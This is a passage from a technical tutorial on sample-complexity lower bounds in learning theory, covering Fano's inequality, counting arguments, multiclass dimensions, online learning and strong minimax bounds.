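The opponent must keep s below both limits. The two limits are of the same order when γ is about K^(−1/3), and s can then be about K^(2/3). For the excess error to be about ε, the group must have probability w of about ε/γ, or εK^(1/3). Collecting s points from the group then takes about s/w draws, or K^(1/3)/ε. With a finite diameter, the number of draws needed for fixed labels therefore grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, however badly the best function in the class fits those labels.

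## When to use Fano's inequality instead of counting

Fano's inequality compares the information a learner needs to find the right pattern with the information in the sample. It therefore works for any list of patterns and for most kinds of noise, whereas counting successful pairs requires clean labels and Assouad's lemma requires a class that realizes every pattern on the shattered set. But it often proves only a modest probability of failure where counting proves that failure is nearly certain. Robert Fano presented the inequality in notes for a course at MIT in 1952, and Ibragimov and Khasminskii later brought it into statistics.

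### Entropy and information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If V takes the value v with probability p(v), its entropy is

> H(V) = sum over v of p(v) log₂(1/p(v)).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a pattern drawn uniformly from a list of N has log₂ N bits. A biased coin is easier to predict, so its entropy is lower. Let h(p) be the entropy of a coin that shows heads with probability p. Then h(0.4) is 0.971 bits and h(0.1) is 0.469 bits.

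The conditional entropy H(V | S) is the average uncertainty about V that remains once we know S. The mutual information I(V; S) = H(V) − H(V | S) is the average amount by which knowing S reduces that uncertainty.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, prove the two facts about information that we need. First, a learner's output contains at most as much information about the pattern as the sample does, because the learner computes its output from the sample. Second, if the noise in each label is independent, the information in m labels is at most the sum of the information in each. A clean label carries at most 1 bit. A label that is right 60% of the time carries at most 1 − h(0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits, because about 0.971 bits of its uncertainty are noise, which remains even when the pattern is known.

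### The inequality and its proof

Suppose a pattern V is drawn uniformly from a list of N patterns. The learner receives a sample S and outputs one pattern, V̂, as its guess. Let P be the probability that V̂ ≠ V.

> **Fano's inequality.** H(V | V̂) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(N − 1).

1. Let E be 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. V and V̂ together determine E, so including E adds no uncertainty: H(V | V̂) = H(V, E | V̂).
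2. Resolve the uncertainty in two stages, first E and then V. This gives H(V, E | V̂) = H(E | V̂) + H(V | V̂, E).
3. The first term is at most h(P), since knowing V̂ cannot raise the average uncertainty about E.
4. For the second term, no uncertainty remains when the guess is right. When it is wrong, which happens with probability P, at most N − 1 patterns are left, and their entropy is at most log₂(N − 1).

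Because V is uniform, H(V | V̂) is log₂ N − I(V; V̂), which is at least log₂ N − I(V; S). Rounding h(P) up to 1 and N − 1 up to N gives the form that most authors use:

> P ≥ 1 − (I(V; S) + 1)/log₂ N.

P is an average over the N patterns in the list, so the learner fails with probability at least P on at least one of them. Since m clean labels carry at most m bits of information, a learner that fails with probability at most δ on every pattern needs m ≥ (1 − δ) log₂ N − 1. For a list of only two patterns, the rounded form is trivial because its right-hand side is never positive, so we have to use the unrounded inequality.

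### Lists of patterns that are far apart

A learner with accuracy ε need not identify the pattern exactly. The usual proof handles this as Kulkarni and colleagues did, by choosing patterns so far apart that no output is within ε of two of them. An accurate output then identifies the pattern. The proof then bounds the information the sample gives about the pattern and applies Fano's inequality.

The Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees that long lists of well-separated patterns exist. Its proof is Kulkarni's pick-and-discard selection, often called greedy selection. Venkataramanan and Johnson (2017), in *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing*, use a version that gives at least e^(0.082d) patterns on d points, any two of which differ on at least a third of the points. Scarlett and Cevher describe the choice of list as something of an art. The list should be long, to make guessing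 harder, and its patterns should produce similar samples, but they must be far enough apart for an accurate output to identify one.

The recipe can fail on small problems. With 20 points and ε = 0.1, greedy selection guarantees only 170 patterns, as we saw. Identifying one of them takes 7.4 bits, but ten clean labels can carry up to 10 bits, so Fano's inequality gives no bound.

Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, remove the need for a list of this kind. They keep all N patterns and count a near miss as a success. Only step 4 of the proof changes. After a success, the true pattern is one of the B patterns in the Hamming ball around the output, so up to log₂ B bits of uncertainty remain. After a failure, it is one of the other N − B. If P now stands for the probability that the output is not even close,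 the rounded result is

> P ≥ 1 − (I(V; S) + 1)/log₂(N/B).

The ratio N/B is roughly the number of regions that the learner has to tell apart.

### Twenty points and ten labels again

There are 2^20 patterns on 20 points, and a ball of radius 2 contains 211 of them, so log₂(N/B) is 12.28. Ten clean labels carry at most 10 bits, so the learner fails with probability at least 1 − 11/12.28, or about 10%.

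The count for ten arbitrary questions uses the same two numbers and limits the success rate to 2^m × B/N. Counting limits the number of outputs and Fano's inequality limits the number of bits, which leads to different formulas:

> counting: success ≤ 2^(m − log₂(N/B))
>
> Fano: success ≤ (m + 1)/log₂(N/B)

When m falls short of log₂(N/B), each missing bit halves the first bound but lowers the second only by a fixed amount.

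| Method | The learner fails with probability at least |
|---|---|
| Fano, 170 patterns far apart | 0% |
| Fano, all patterns, near misses allowed | 10.4% |
| The same without rounding | 13.8% |
| Averaging proof | 16.7% |
| Count for ten arbitrary questions | 79.4% |
| Count using the unseen points | 94.5% |

With 100 points and 50 labels, Fano's inequality guarantees a failure probability of at least 8.7%, while the counting argument for arbitrary questions guarantees at least 98.3%. As the number of points grows, with half as many labels as points, Fano's bound tends to 5.8% and the counting bound to 100%.

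Most of the loss occurs because the inequality uses only the average amount of information, and rounding accounts for little of it. Suppose a device is given the true pattern. With probability 86.2% it returns a random pattern within distance 2 of the true one, and otherwise it returns a random pattern farther away. The device provides exactly 10 bits of information, and a learner that copies its output succeeds 86.2% of the time. A proof that uses only the 10-bit figure therefore cannot show a failure probability above 13.8%. Ten yes-or-no answers cannot imitate the device, because they allow only 1,024 different outputs.

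The inequality also doesn't account for which labels the ten bits describe. We can correct this by fixing the sample and applying the unrounded inequality only to the ten unseen points. As in the count, any guess is close enough to 56 of the 1,024 possible label patterns on those points. The inequality then gives exactly 94.5%, but it uses the same inputs as the count, so it has no advantage.

The same contrast appears in group testing, where one test on a pooled sample shows whether anyone in the group is infected. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge, 2013) proves that with T tests and M possible sets of infected people, the probability of finding the right set is at most 2^T/M. Chan and colleagues had earlier proved an upper bound of T/log₂ M. *Strong converses for group testing in the finite blocklength regime* (2015) attributes the weaker bound to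 the use of Fano's inequality, and *Group Testing* (2019) calls the tighter one the counting bound. If 10 people in 500 are infected, M is about 2^67.7. With 60 tests, the counting bound on the probability of success is 0.5%, while the earlier bound is 89%.

In information theory, a strong converse shows that the failure probability tends to 1, while a weak converse shows only that it stays above some positive constant. Fano's inequality usually gives a weak converse.

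### What changes when labels are noisy

Now suppose there are 100 shattered points, each observed label is right 60% of the time, and the learner gets 1,000 examples. A wrong guess at one point adds 0.002 to the excess error, so a learner with excess error at most 0.02 can get at most ten labels wrong. Counting outputs is useless here because the sample can contain any of 2^1000 label sequences, while there are only 2^100 ways to label the points, so the resulting upper bound on the success rate is far above 1.

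The 1,000 examples still carry at most 29 bits, at 0.029 bits each. A ball of radius 10 contains about 2^44.1 patterns, so the learner needs to narrow the patterns down by about 55.9 bits. It therefore fails with probability at least 1 − 30/55.9, or about 46%. To fail at most 5% of the time, it would need at least 1,793 examples. The distance-based form matters here too, because the original inequality, applied to the greedy list of separated patterns, gives a failure probability of just 2%. That list is guaranteed to supply only 30.7 bits.

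The same calculation produces the factor 1/ε² for any number of points d. Let each label be right with probability 1/2 + γ, and set γ = 5ε, which requires ε ≤ 1/10. A learner with excess error at most ε then guesses at most a tenth of the labels wrongly. A ball of that radius contains at most 2^(0.469d) patterns, and each example carries at most 4γ² = 100ε² bits. The learner therefore needs

> m ≥ ((1 − δ) × 0.531d − 1)/(100ε²).

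For δ = 1/4 and large d this is about d/(251ε²), compared with the d/(1600ε²) that Zhang obtained from Assouad's lemma.

### A count that allows for noise

Venkataramanan and Johnson show that we can prove more than a weak converse for a noisy problem. Their proof compares the samples that each pattern produces with those from one fixed distribution Q, such as labels chosen by fair coin tosses. For a pattern b and a sample S, the ratio P_b(S)/Q(S) measures how much more likely S is under b than under Q. We take any threshold c and first suppose that the learner must name the pattern exactly.

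1. Consider the samples on which the learner correctly names b and the ratio is at most c. Their total probability under b is at most c times the probability, under Q, that the learner names b.
2. Add these up over all N patterns. The learner names one pattern at a time, so its probabilities of naming each one under Q add up to at most 1. The sum is therefore at most c, and the average over patterns is at most c/N.
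3. The only other successes occur on samples with a ratio above c. The learner's average success rate is therefore at most

> c/N + P(ratio > c).

With m clean labels at fixed points, every sample that b can produce has ratio 2^m. Setting c = 2^m turns the bound into 2^m/N, which is the counting bound. If near misses count as correct, one output can be correct for B patterns, and the first term becomes cB/N.

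In the example with 100 points, each right label multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and each wrong one by 0.8. The ratio exceeds 2^48.4 only if at least 634 of the 1,000 labels are right, which has a probability of about 1.5%. With that threshold the first term is about 0.6%, so the learner succeeds at most about 2.1% of the time. This gives a lower bound of almost 98% on the failure probability, compared with 46% from Fano's inequality. The bound is stronger because it uses the whole distribution of the evidence, while Fano's inequality uses only the mean.

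Venkataramanan and Johnson argue that this approach can always replace Fano's inequality and give a tighter bound. They also derive Fano's inequality from their own inequality. However, their approach requires a bound on how often the evidence is unusually strong. Fano's inequality uses only the average strength of the evidence, which is often easier to calculate and is enough if we want to know only how the number of examples grows.

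### An extra logarithm from noise

Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, used Fano's inequality to find an effect of noise that earlier VC-dimension bounds had missed. In their setting, some function in the class gives the true labels, but noise flips each label in the sample with probability η. The learner's output may disagree with the true function with probability at most ε. As ε shrinks, the noise rate stays fixed, whereas in the proofs of the 1/ε² bound the opponent brings the labels closer to fair coin tosses.

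Their main example is the class of unions of k intervals, which has VC dimension d = 2k. The points are drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the learner may know this.

1. Cut the line into k equal stretches and each stretch into 1/(4ε) equal pieces. Each function in the construction labels one piece of every stretch 1 and everything else 0, so it labels a share 4ε of the line 1.
2. Keep only functions that pairwise choose different pieces in at least half the stretches. Any two of them then disagree with probability at least 4ε, and no output can be within ε of both. Greedy selection leaves about (1/(16ε))^(k/2) functions, so the learner has to acquire roughly (d/4) log₂(1/(16ε)) bits.
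3. One noisy label carries at most h(η + 4ε(1 − 2η)) − h(η) bits. For a fixed noise rate strictly between 0 and 1/2, this is of order ε(1 − 2η)².

Dividing the bits needed by the bits per label shows that the number of examples is at least of order

> d log(1/ε)/(ε(1 − 2η)²).

Without noise, the same construction gives a bound of only d/ε. Labels of 1 are rare, but from a clean one the learner can identify which piece the true function uses in that stretch, which provides about log₂(1/ε) bits. This cancels the logarithm in the number of bits needed. When noise flips 40% of the labels, nearly every 1 in the sample is a flipped 0, so the cancellation disappears. At ε = 0.001, a clean label carries at most 0.038 bits on average, and a noisy one at most 0.00047.

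The bound also holds for rectangles and half-spaces, because they can reproduce the restricted unions of intervals. Gentile and Helmbold give an upper bound of the same order for a fixed noise rate and fixed δ when the learner knows D. They do not claim the extra logarithm for every class of VC dimension d.

Their method also covers learners that choose which points to ask about. If the class contains N functions so far apart that no output is within ε of two of them, the learner needs at least

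> m ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂(N − 1) − 1)/(1 − h(η))

noisy answers. For the 1,024 patterns on 20 points from the Golay code, with η = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, this is 293 answers. With clean answers to arbitrary questions, ten would be enough. The learner may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, because an answer still carries at most 1 − h(η) bits.

The noise can be deliberate. Suppose that two functions differ only at a point of probability ε, and that an opponent gets to replace each example with probability η. The opponent always uses that point, with the wrong label, as the replacement. The learner then sees the point with the right label with probability (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label with probability η. These are equal at η = ε/(1 + ε), so the sample contains no information about which function is true, however many examples it has. Below that rate learning is possible, but the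 number of examples needed grows without limit as η approaches it.

### Choosing a method

| Labels | Patterns available | What the proof should show | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at random points | All | Failure is very likely | Count using the unseen points |
| Clean answers to chosen questions | Any list | Failure is very likely | Count of outputs |
| Noisy | All | The average error is large | Assouad's lemma |
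| Noisy | A list with gaps | How the number of examples grows | Fano's inequality |
| Noisy | Any list | Failure is very likely | The threshold argument of Venkataramanan and Johnson |

If the labels are noiseless and the points are random, there is little reason to use anything but counting, which needs no information theory and gives the highest failure probability. If the class realizes only some of the label patterns, we can still count those that fit the sample and lie close to one output, but the number may be harder to find.

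Assouad's lemma suits noisy labels when all patterns are available, and it bounds the average error directly. If the list omits some patterns, it may lack the neighbouring patterns that the lemma compares. In Gentile and Helmbold's construction, for example, changing one function into another means replacing a whole piece. Fano's inequality requires only the length of the list, the distances between its patterns and a bound on the information that the data give about the pattern.

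Either method works for many problems. Venkataramanan and Johnson quote the statistician Lucien Birgé's view that Fano's inequality could replace Assouad's lemma "in almost any practical case". The resulting bound may be weaker by a constant factor, and Fano's inequality needs enough patterns for log₂(N/B) to be well above 1. When a proof compares only two patterns, as in the bounds that grow with ln(1/δ), calculating directly how much their samples overlap is simpler.

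## More than two labels, several correct answers, and predictions made in sequence

So far every label has been 0 or 1, and nearly every learner has received all its examples before predicting. The pairing argument needs only patterns that agree on everything the learner has seen, and for which no single prediction at an unseen point is right for all of them. Such patterns still exist with richer labels or with predictions made one at a time, but they no longer have to come from a shattered set.

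### When every point can take any of k labels

Suppose that H produces every assignment of k labels to d points, which makes k^d patterns. Instead of pairs, the patterns now form groups of k that differ only at an unseen point v. The learner makes the same prediction at v for a whole group, and it is right for at most one of the k patterns. It is therefore wrong at v for at least a share 1 − 1/k of the patterns. The rest of the basic proof goes through as before, so under equal weights some pattern gives the learner an average error of at least

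> (1 − 1/k)(1 − 1/d)^m.

The count of successful pairs changes more. If n points are unseen, k^n patterns fit the sample, and C(n, j)(k − 1)^j of them differ from the learner's output at exactly j unseen points. The table gives the results for 20 points, 10 examples and ε = 0.1, so the learner may get two labels wrong.

| Labels | Average error on some pattern, at least | Largest share of successful pairs |
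|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.299 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.34% |
| 4 | 0.449 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.00004% |

Going from two labels to ten less than doubles the average error, but it cuts the learner's chance of success from 5.5% to about one in 2.7 million.

A class can produce many patterns and still be easy to learn. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) uses a class with one function for every subset A of n points. The function labels each point in A with the name of the whole subset, "A", and every other point with a star. The class produces 2^n patterns, but a single label other than the star identifies the entire function. A learner that answers with the star until it sees another label needs ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or 461 for ε = δ = 0.01, whatever n is. A lower bound requires some labels to remain uncertain after the learner has seen the others.

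The same construction widens the gap between proper and improper learners, which was at most a logarithmic factor with two labels. Suppose we keep only the functions for which A contains half of the points, and let D be uniform on the points outside A, so that every example is labeled with a star. A proper learner must return the function of some subset B of the same size, and its error is small only if B is almost the same as A. It cannot reliably find such a B until it has seen most of the points outside A. An improper learner can predict the star everywhere. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz combine these classes for all n into one class that improper learners can learn and proper learners cannot.

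### Two candidate labels at each point

Few classes produce all k^d patterns, but the opponent does not need them all. *On Learning Sets and Functions* (Natarajan, 1989) generalized the VC dimension to functions with more than two values. The Natarajan dimension of H is the size of the largest set of points for which we can choose two different candidate labels at each point so that H produces every pattern formed by taking one of the two candidates at each point.

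The opponent uses only these 2^d patterns, so the two-label proof applies unchanged. A learner could predict a third label at an unseen point, but this would be wrong for both patterns in the pair. The earlier lower bounds therefore hold with the Natarajan dimension in place of the VC dimension, including the one with a heavy point, which grows like d/ε.

Suppose a linear classifier has a separate list of n weights for each of k labels and predicts the label whose weighted sum of the n features is largest. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the Natarajan dimension of the class of such classifiers is at most nk, and report that it is at least (n − 1)(k − 1). For 100 features and ten labels, the dimension is between 891 and 1,000. By the counting formula m ≥ (1 − 2ε)d, with d at least 891, a learner with ε = 0.1 and δ below 1/2 needs at least 713 examples.

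The idea also works for real-valued functions. *Bounds on the number of examples needed for learning functions* proves lower bounds by showing that every nontrivial class of functions contains a "hard binary-valued subproblem". For some natural classes, such as nondecreasing functions, this approach loses at most a logarithmic factor, even though a real number can carry far more information than one bit.

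Using only two of the k labels reduces the average error by at most a factor of two, although the table shows that it reduces the probability of failure by much more. For a finite number of labels, the two-label argument also correctly determines which classes are learnable. Some learner needs at most on the order of (d log k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples for a class of Natarajan dimension d, so the class is learnable if and only if d is finite. With infinitely many labels, log k is infinite and this bound gives no guarantee. Natarajan asked whether a finite dimension is still enough for learnability in that case, and the question stayed open until 2022.

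### One neighbour at every point

The answer depends on a weaker condition that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz introduced. It requires a finite, nonempty set of patterns in which every pattern has a neighbour at each point, meaning another pattern in the set that differs from it only at that point. Later authors call such a set a pseudo-cube. The DS dimension of H is the largest number of points on which the patterns of H include a pseudo-cube.

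With two labels, a pseudo-cube has to contain all 2^d patterns, because we can reach any pattern from any other by changing one label at a time. With more labels it can be much sparser. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example with six patterns on two points:

> (1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 4), (5, 4), (5, 6), (1, 6).

Each pattern shares its first label with one neighbour in the list and its second label with the other, and the last pattern is a neighbour of the first. If we draw the patterns as corners and connect neighbours, we get a hexagon. This set of patterns has DS dimension 2. Its Natarajan dimension is only 1, because no two first labels both occur with the same two second labels.

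The pairing step still works. Suppose we choose a pattern at random from the pseudo-cube and tell the learner its labels at every point except v. The extra labels can only help the learner. At least two patterns still fit, and they all have different labels at v. If e patterns fit, the learner's prediction is wrong for at least e − 1 of them, which is at least half. So the learner is wrong at any unseen point with probability at least 1/2, and its average error on some pattern is at least (1/2)(1 − 1/d)^m, as in the two-label case.

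The original count fails here because it assumed that every combination of labels at the unseen points is possible and equally common. In the hexagon, the second label can be 2, 4 or 6, but once the learner has seen a 1 at the first point, 4 is ruled out. The labels it has seen now carry information about the others, though never enough to determine one. The conclusion of the count still holds, because if we go through the unseen points one by one, the next prediction is wrong with probability at least 1/2, whatever happened at the earlier points. The number of mistakes is therefore at least as likely to be large as the number of heads in fair coin tosses, one for each unseen point, and the limit of 5.5% for 20 points and ten examples holds for any class of DS dimension 20.

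The heavy-point argument also works here. If we fix the label at one point, the remaining patterns still have neighbours at all the other points, so they form a pseudo-cube with one point fewer. This gives a lower bound of order DS/ε.

For a finite number of labels k, the DS dimension is at least the Natarajan dimension and at most 5 log₂ k times as large, so one is finite exactly when the other is. This can fail with infinitely many labels. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, construct a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. No learner can learn this class, but a proof that relies on freely combining two candidate labels per point could use only one point.

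Their picture of such a pseudo-cube on three points has 54 patterns and 27 labels, nine for each point. The patterns are the triangles of a triangulated surface, and the labels are its corners. If the learner knows one label, six patterns remain, arranged in a hexagon like the one above. If it knows two labels, two patterns remain, and the two possible values of the third label are equally likely. Brukhim and colleagues obtain similar patterns on any number of points with a construction from higher-dimensional geometry.

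They also prove the converse, that every class of finite DS dimension is learnable. A pseudo-cube must be finite because the lower bound is proved by choosing a pattern uniformly at random. Brukhim and colleagues describe an infinite class that is learnable even though every function in it has a neighbour at every point.

*Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) still listed a gap between a lower bound proportional to DS and an upper bound proportional to DS^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. Hanneke and colleagues credit Pabbaraju with determining the optimal number of examples in 2026. That work builds on *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026), which studies sets in which each pattern has at least r − 1 neighbours at each point, instead of at least one. In such a set, the learner is wrong at an unseen point with probability at least 1 − 1/r, so these sets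 cover the cases between the pseudo-cube and k free labels.

### Several correct answers

A theorem can have many valid proofs, and a chess position can have several winning moves. Hanneke and colleagues study tasks like these. Each function in H now gives every point a set of at most l correct labels, and the learner's single prediction is correct if it belongs to that set. Suppose first that the learner sees all the correct labels for each example.

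When a point can have several correct labels, two patterns that differ at an unseen point may not force a mistake. Take the class of all functions that give each point either the set {1, 2} or the set {1, 3}. Every combination of these sets occurs on any number of points, but a learner that always answers 1 is never wrong. The opponent needs a family of candidate sets at each point with no label common to all of them. Such a family may need more than two sets. For example, any two of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} share a label, but no label is in all three.

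If a family of sets has no common label, then some l + 1 or fewer of its sets have no common label either. This is because any set A in the family has at most l labels, and each of them is missing from some other set in the family. Taking one such set for each label in A, together with A itself, gives at most l + 1 sets with no common label.

Suppose each of d points has such a family of at most l + 1 sets, and H produces every combination of one set per point. The opponent chooses one set per point from its family, independently and uniformly at random. Whatever the learner answers at an unseen point, at least one set in that point's family excludes the answer, so the learner is wrong with probability at least 1/(l + 1). For l = 1 this bound is 1/2, as in the pairing argument.

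With the three sets above, where l = 2, there are 3⁴ = 81 patterns on four points. For any sample vector and unseen point v, we can sort these patterns into 27 groups of three that differ only at v. Answering 1 at v is wrong only for {2, 3}, and each of the other two answers is also wrong for exactly one set. With two examples, a learner that makes no mistakes on points it has seen therefore has an average error of exactly (1/3)(3/4)² = 0.1875, compared with 0.281 for two labels.

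Adding a heavy point makes the bound grow as ε shrinks. If the largest number of points with such families is d ≥ 2, Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner needs more than

> (d − 1)/(8(l + 1)ε)

examples, provided that ε is at most 1/(8(l + 1)) and δ is below 1/(4(l + 1)). For l = 2, d = 1,001 and ε = 0.01, that is at least 4,167. When there are finitely many labels, a class is learnable from full sets exactly when this d is finite.

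With infinitely many labels and one correct answer per point, a condition on neighbours determines whether a class can be learned, but its natural extension fails when a point can have l ≥ 2 correct answers. Suppose a hundred candidate sets remain at an unseen point, and all but one contain the label 1. The hundred sets may have no common label, yet a learner that answers 1 is wrong for only one of them. Hanneke and colleagues therefore require separate groups of at most l + 1 candidates, each without a common label, that together cover a fixed fraction of the patterns at every point. Any answer is wrong for at least one candidate in each group, so the total share of mistakes cannot become negligible.

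### Seeing only one of the correct answers

Training data rarely list every correct answer. A mathematician's proof, for example, shows that one answer is correct but gives no information about the others. Hanneke and colleagues call such an example a demonstration, and require the learner to succeed whichever correct answers the demonstrator chooses to show.

Three labels are enough to make demonstrations useless in a case where full sets are as informative as possible. Write a bit b(x), 0 or 1, at every point x. The class contains two kinds of functions:

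- For every choice of bits b there is a function whose correct answers at x are 1 and 2 + b(x), so the set is {1, 2} or {1, 3}.
- One further function, g, has the correct answers {2, 3} everywhere.

A single full set shows which kind the true function is. If the set is {2, 3}, the learner answers 2 from then on, and otherwise it answers 1. It never makes a mistake. Asking whether 1 is correct at one point would work just as well.

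Now suppose that the demonstrator always shows 2 + b(x). This answer is correct for both kinds of function, so the demonstrations say nothing about which kind is true. The opponent spreads D evenly over n points, tosses a fair coin for each bit, and picks g with probability 1/3 and the function with bits b with probability 2/3. At an unseen point:

- The answer 1 is wrong if the true function is g, which has probability 1/3.
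- The answer 2 is wrong if the true function is not g and the bit is 1, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
- The answer 3 is wrong if the true function is not g and the bit is 0, which also has probability 1/3.

The average error is therefore at least (1/3)(1 − 1/n)^m. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 points, this bound is 0.33, and the opponent can keep it close to 1/3 for any number of demonstrations by adding more points.

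The sets {1, 2 + b(x)} and {2, 3} share only the label 2 + b(x). A learner that does well for both functions on the same demonstrations must usually predict this shared label. The shared labels can be 2 or 3 in any combination, so the two-label proof rules this out. More generally, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations if and only if the intersections of at most l + 1 of its functions are learnable from full sets.

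Even when demonstrations are sufficient, the learner may need on the order of 1/ε^l of them, instead of the 1/ε examples needed when each shows the full set of correct labels. For l = 2, take a grid of points with 100 rows and 100 columns, and let the labels be 1 and 2. At each point, a coin toss chooses one label that is always correct. The other label is also correct, unless it is 1 and the point is in a secret row, or it is 2 and the point is in a secret column. If the demonstrator always shows the label chosen by the coin, the learner learns nothing about the secret row or column. At an unseen point, either answer is wrong with probability 1/2 × 1/100. After 5,000 demonstrations the sample still misses 61% of the grid on average, so the average error is at least 0.3%. With full sets of correct labels, 2,000 examples almost certainly reveal the secret row and column. The learner can then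 answer 1 outside the secret row and 2 inside it, which leaves only one point in 10,000 in doubt, where the row and column cross.

### Predictions made in sequence

In each round of online learning, an adversary presents a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true one. There is no training phase and no distribution D, but some function in H must agree with all the revealed labels. The learner tries to make few mistakes in total.

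The adversary can choose each point based on the labels so far, which makes even simple classes hard. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, but the adversary can choose points as in a binary search. It starts with the point 4. If the label is 1, the threshold lies further right and the next point is 6, and if the label is 0, the next point is 2. The third point, which is 1, 3, 5 or 7, is again in the middle of the remaining range. All eight sequences of three labels are possible, each for a different position of the threshold.

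These choices form a Littlestone tree, named after Nick Littlestone, who introduced this way of counting mistakes in 1988. Each node of the tree holds a point, with one branch for each label, and H shatters the tree if every path from top to bottom agrees with some function in H. The Littlestone dimension is the largest depth d of a complete tree that H shatters. It is at least the VC dimension, because we can turn a shattered set into a tree by giving each point its own level and putting it at every node there. The Littlestone dimension of thresholds on the real line is infinite, because the search can go on for any number of rounds.

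The proof of a lower bound uses an adversary that tosses a fair coin for each label and follows the corresponding branch. Even if the learner knows the whole tree, each toss is independent of everything it has seen, so each prediction is wrong with probability 1/2. Over d rounds the learner makes d/2 mistakes on average. This average runs over all the paths, so on some path, and hence for some function in H, the learner makes at least d/2 mistakes in expectation. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can always reveal the label that the learner did not predict, which forces d mistakes. Littlestone showed that d is the optimal mistake bound for deterministic learners.

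For randomized learners, d/2 is not always the best bound. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, allow trees whose paths have different lengths, and prove that the optimal expected number of mistakes is half the largest average length of a random path. For example, the class of functions that label at most one of three points 1 has Littlestone dimension 1, so a complete tree forces only half a mistake on average. An adversary that labels the three points at random, one after another, and stops at the first 1 lasts 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 rounds on average, which forces 0.875 expected mistakes. With more points, the expected number of mistakes approaches 1.

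In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz extended Littlestone's characterization to sequences that no function in H labels perfectly. Filmus and colleagues show that if the best function makes M mistakes, the optimal randomized learner makes M plus a number of order √(Md) + d, where d is the Littlestone dimension. Dividing by the number of rounds m and writing L* = M/m gives an excess of order √(L*d/m) + d/m. For fixed δ, the bound for random samples with noisy labels has the same form, but there d is the VC dimension.

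With more than two labels, each node of the tree has two candidate labels, much as in Natarajan's definition. Two candidates are enough to determine learnability in the online setting even when there are infinitely many labels, which was not true for random examples. Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* that, for any number of labels, a class is learnable in the agnostic online setting if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

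## Checking such a proof: what it does not show

In all the proofs so far, an opponent chooses a problem that defeats the learner. To check such a proof, or a conclusion drawn from it, we need to know when the opponent chooses, what it can choose from, and what information the learner has.

### A different bad distribution for each sample size

In the basic proof, the opponent spreads D evenly over 2m shattered points, so D depends on the sample size m. The bad labelling depends on the learner as well. Because the problem changes with the sample size, the proof does not show that more data cannot help on a fixed problem.

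Suppose that H contains every labelling of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. H has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. Now let D give these numbers the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A learner that memorizes clean labels can be wrong only on the unseen mass, which after m examples has the average

> sum over i of 2^(−i) × (1 − 2^(−i))^m ≈ 1/(m ln 2).

After 100 examples, the unseen mass is about 1.4%, regardless of the labels or how badly the learner guesses. The table compares it with the unseen mass under two uniform distributions.

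| Examples (m) | Probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Uniform on 200 points | Uniform on 2m points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | 61% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.014% | practically 0 | 61% |

The uniform distribution on 200 points is bad for a learner with 100 examples, but a learner with 1,000 examples has seen nearly all the points. The opponent has to switch to 2,000 points to keep the unseen mass at 61%.

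*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) uses this memorizing learner to study how the error falls as data accumulate. Probabilities that halve from one number to the next are a favourable case. If the probability of the number i is proportional to 1/i², the numbers not yet seen after 100 examples still have a total probability of about 7%, and halving this unseen mass takes four times as many examples. If the probability is proportional to 1/i^1.1, halving the unseen mass takes about 2,000 times as many. The unseen mass tends to zero for every fixed distribution on the whole numbers, but no single sample size makes it small for all of them.

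### One problem that stays bad

A stronger kind of theorem, which Antos and Lugosi call a strong minimax lower bound, keeps the distribution and labelling function fixed as the sample grows. It shows that for every learner there is one distribution and one labelling function on which the average error exceeds the bound at infinitely many sample sizes.

Some classes have no such bound of order 1/m. In a finite class, any learner that returns a consistent function from the class has an average error that falls exponentially on every fixed problem, because a function with error p fits all m examples with probability (1 − p)^m. The worst case over all problems still falls only like 1/m. The error can fall exponentially on every fixed problem even when the VC dimension is infinite. Antos and Lugosi give the class of functions that label finitely many real numbers 1 and all others 0. A learner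 that predicts 1 only at points labeled 1 in the sample can be wrong at only finitely many points. Only those with positive probability contribute to its error, and the probability that the sample misses any of them falls exponentially.

Antos and Lugosi's main example of a class with a strong bound uses k separate copies of the interval from 0 to 1. Each function has its own threshold in each copy, with label 1 up to the threshold and 0 beyond it. The VC dimension is k, and D is uniform. In each copy, the threshold could be anywhere in the gap between the last point seen with label 1 and the first seen with label 0. More data make the gaps smaller but never close them. Antos and Lugosi prove that for every learner some fixed set of thresholds keeps the average error above (1 − η)k/(2m) for infinitely many m, however small the positive number η is.

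The result applies to many geometric classes. For half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions, there is one fixed problem on which the average error is at least about 500/m for infinitely many m. The heavy-point argument gave a lower bound of about 184/m, using a distribution that changes with m.

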